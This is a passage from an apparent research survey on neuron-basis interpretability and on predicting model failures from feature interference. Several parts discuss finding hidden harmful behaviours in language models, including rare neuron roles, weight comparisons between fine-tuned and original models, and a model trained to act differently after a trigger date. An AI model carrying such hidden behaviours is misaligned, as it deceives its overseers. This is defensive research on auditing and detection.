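A network's MLP neurons don't depend on the sample used to study them, so if a model has a neuron for something rare, an unlucky sample can't remove it. Researchers turned to learned dictionaries because single neurons often seemed to respond to unrelated things, but several studies in 2026 reopened the question of whether to use neurons instead. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, with no extra training.

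In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers had misread the early evidence for superposition. Cammarata counts each neuron twice, once for its positive activations and once for its negative ones. By this count, roughly 90% of the neurons in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These percentages depend on how many of a neuron's weak activations one includes. Many neurons that appear to mix several jobs turn out to have extended a single one. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain the original letters.

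*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also from Goodfire, tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through a few of its many "expert" MLPs. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neurons' activations to zero raised the prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then experimented on individual neurons and wrote a short description of each. Given only a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

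The descriptions also made it possible to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is encouraging for finding rare inputs, because it shows that a description can lead to inputs outside the sample it was based on. But it is easier to construct a stronger example of a neuron's known role than an example of a role nobody has noticed.

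Tigges and colleagues document a neuron that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. If tornadoes accounted for one in 10,000 of the neuron's activations, 100 random examples would have only a 1% chance of including one. The neuron's description would be "Colorado", which would be right for almost every activation. If the rare role were harmful, researchers could still study the neuron, but its description would give them no sign of that role.

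Researchers can also learn about a neuron from its output. An active MLP neuron always adds the same direction to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, and researchers can read that direction from the weights without any examples. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that makes the model more likely to write "John". It is active in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in another about who wrote one of the Gospels. An automated description, based on when the neuron is active, does not mention John, but the output shows what the two cases have in common. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time.

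In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on safety tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons were more useful for discovering hidden behaviours. Shone and Dunlap helped an auditor find such behaviours by comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They also developed methods that find hidden behaviours from the weights.

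Comparing weights doesn't require an input that triggers the behaviour, which is an advantage when the harmful behaviour is rare. However, it requires a copy of the model from before it learned the behaviour. If the model had learned during its original training to behave differently in 2032, there might be no harmless version to compare it with.

Two replies to Goodfire cast doubt on how far its findings extend. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9% or less. The largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest did (21.5% compared with 37.9%), but a larger number (about 286,000 compared with 14,000). The largest model's total averages roughly 4,600 neurons in each of its 62 layers, while most dictionaries use at most a few hundred active latents at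 one layer.

The other reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), asks which texts the findings are based on and proposes tests on jailbreaks, nonsense and "glitch" tokens, which make models behave strangely. The same concern applies to the loss figure, which is an average over ordinary text. Researchers can read neurons directly without learning a dictionary from samples, but most of what they report about neurons still comes from sampled text.

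### Predicting failures on untested combinations

Low-probability estimation is used to predict how often a model will produce some output. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead try to predict which combinations of concepts a model will get wrong, without running the model on those combinations. They start from the interference between overlapping features, as with red and green in the colour example. In theory, a perfect decoder could still separate such features, but only if there were no noise. Lu and colleagues assume that real models are imperfect decoders and make more mistakes when the features' directions overlap more.

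They call their measure compositional interference. For $n$ directions $a_1,\dots,a_n$ it is

$$\mathrm{CI}=\max_i\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\ne i}|\cos(a_i,a_j)|.$$

For each direction, the formula adds up the overlaps with the other directions and divides by the total number of directions. The interference is the largest result. Two directions at right angles have an interference of zero. Red and green are 120 degrees apart, so they have a cosine of −0.5 and an interference of 0.25. The interference for all three colours, the combination in which every reading was zero, is 0.33.

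For the question "What is the birth year of the author of *1984*?", the researchers run the model on two simpler questions, about the author of *1984* and the birth year of George Orwell, and record the activation at the last token of each. Activations for the same type of question tend to be similar whatever the content, so the researchers subtract the average for that type. They then calculate the interference between the two results without running the combined question. The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of concepts. A list of 1,000 concepts has 499,500 pairs, but the method needs activations only for the 1,000 concepts.

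Lu and colleagues first tested the measure on small transformers trained from scratch to carry out artificial commands such as "jump twice". They varied model size and the share of possible commands used in training. In every model that got between 20% and 99% of the test commands right, ranking the commands by interference identified difficult ones significantly better than a random order.

The experiments on two-step questions used three open language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and kept only questions whose separate steps the model answered correctly. A wrong answer therefore showed a failure to combine the steps. When the questions for Llama 3.2 3B were grouped by interference, the correlation between a group's interference and its accuracy was −0.855. The other two models gave similarly strong results. Averaging within groups removes much of the noise, so interference predicts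 accuracy less reliably for single questions than for groups.

They also predicted which facts a model would fail to recall in another language. They took the activation for a fact from an English question and represented the other language by a set of directions found in ordinary text. Interference predicted errors better than the baseline, a model's overall error rate, for every language on Llama 3.2 3B and for every language on the other two models except Chinese on Qwen2.5 14B. That model learned from a lot of Chinese text, so it may recall facts in Chinese directly instead of combining an English fact with a language.

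The method still needs some test results. The researchers chose which layer to use by checking predictions on 10% of the data, which requires some combinations with known outcomes. These are easy to obtain for wrong answers to factual questions, but there may be none for a catastrophe. A layer that works well for facts also may not work for dangerous behaviour.

A wrong answer is also different from a harmful action. Researchers might be able to use interference to predict that a model will fail to recognise a dangerous request in an unfamiliar language, but Lu and colleagues did not test this. In Hilton's example, harm follows when three neurons correctly detect three details at once, so a search for failures could rank that combination among the safest.

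Someone also has to name the concepts and supply examples of each. A dictionary's latents could provide the list instead. Lu and colleagues suggest this as a possible next step, though they avoided latents in this work because using them involves further assumptions. A dictionary with 262,000 latents has about 34 billion pairs, and a computer can calculate the angles between them from the decoder alone. But when L0 is too low, latents mix features, and their directions overlap more than those of the true features. A high interference score could then come from a fault in the dictionary, even if the two features are well separated in the language model.
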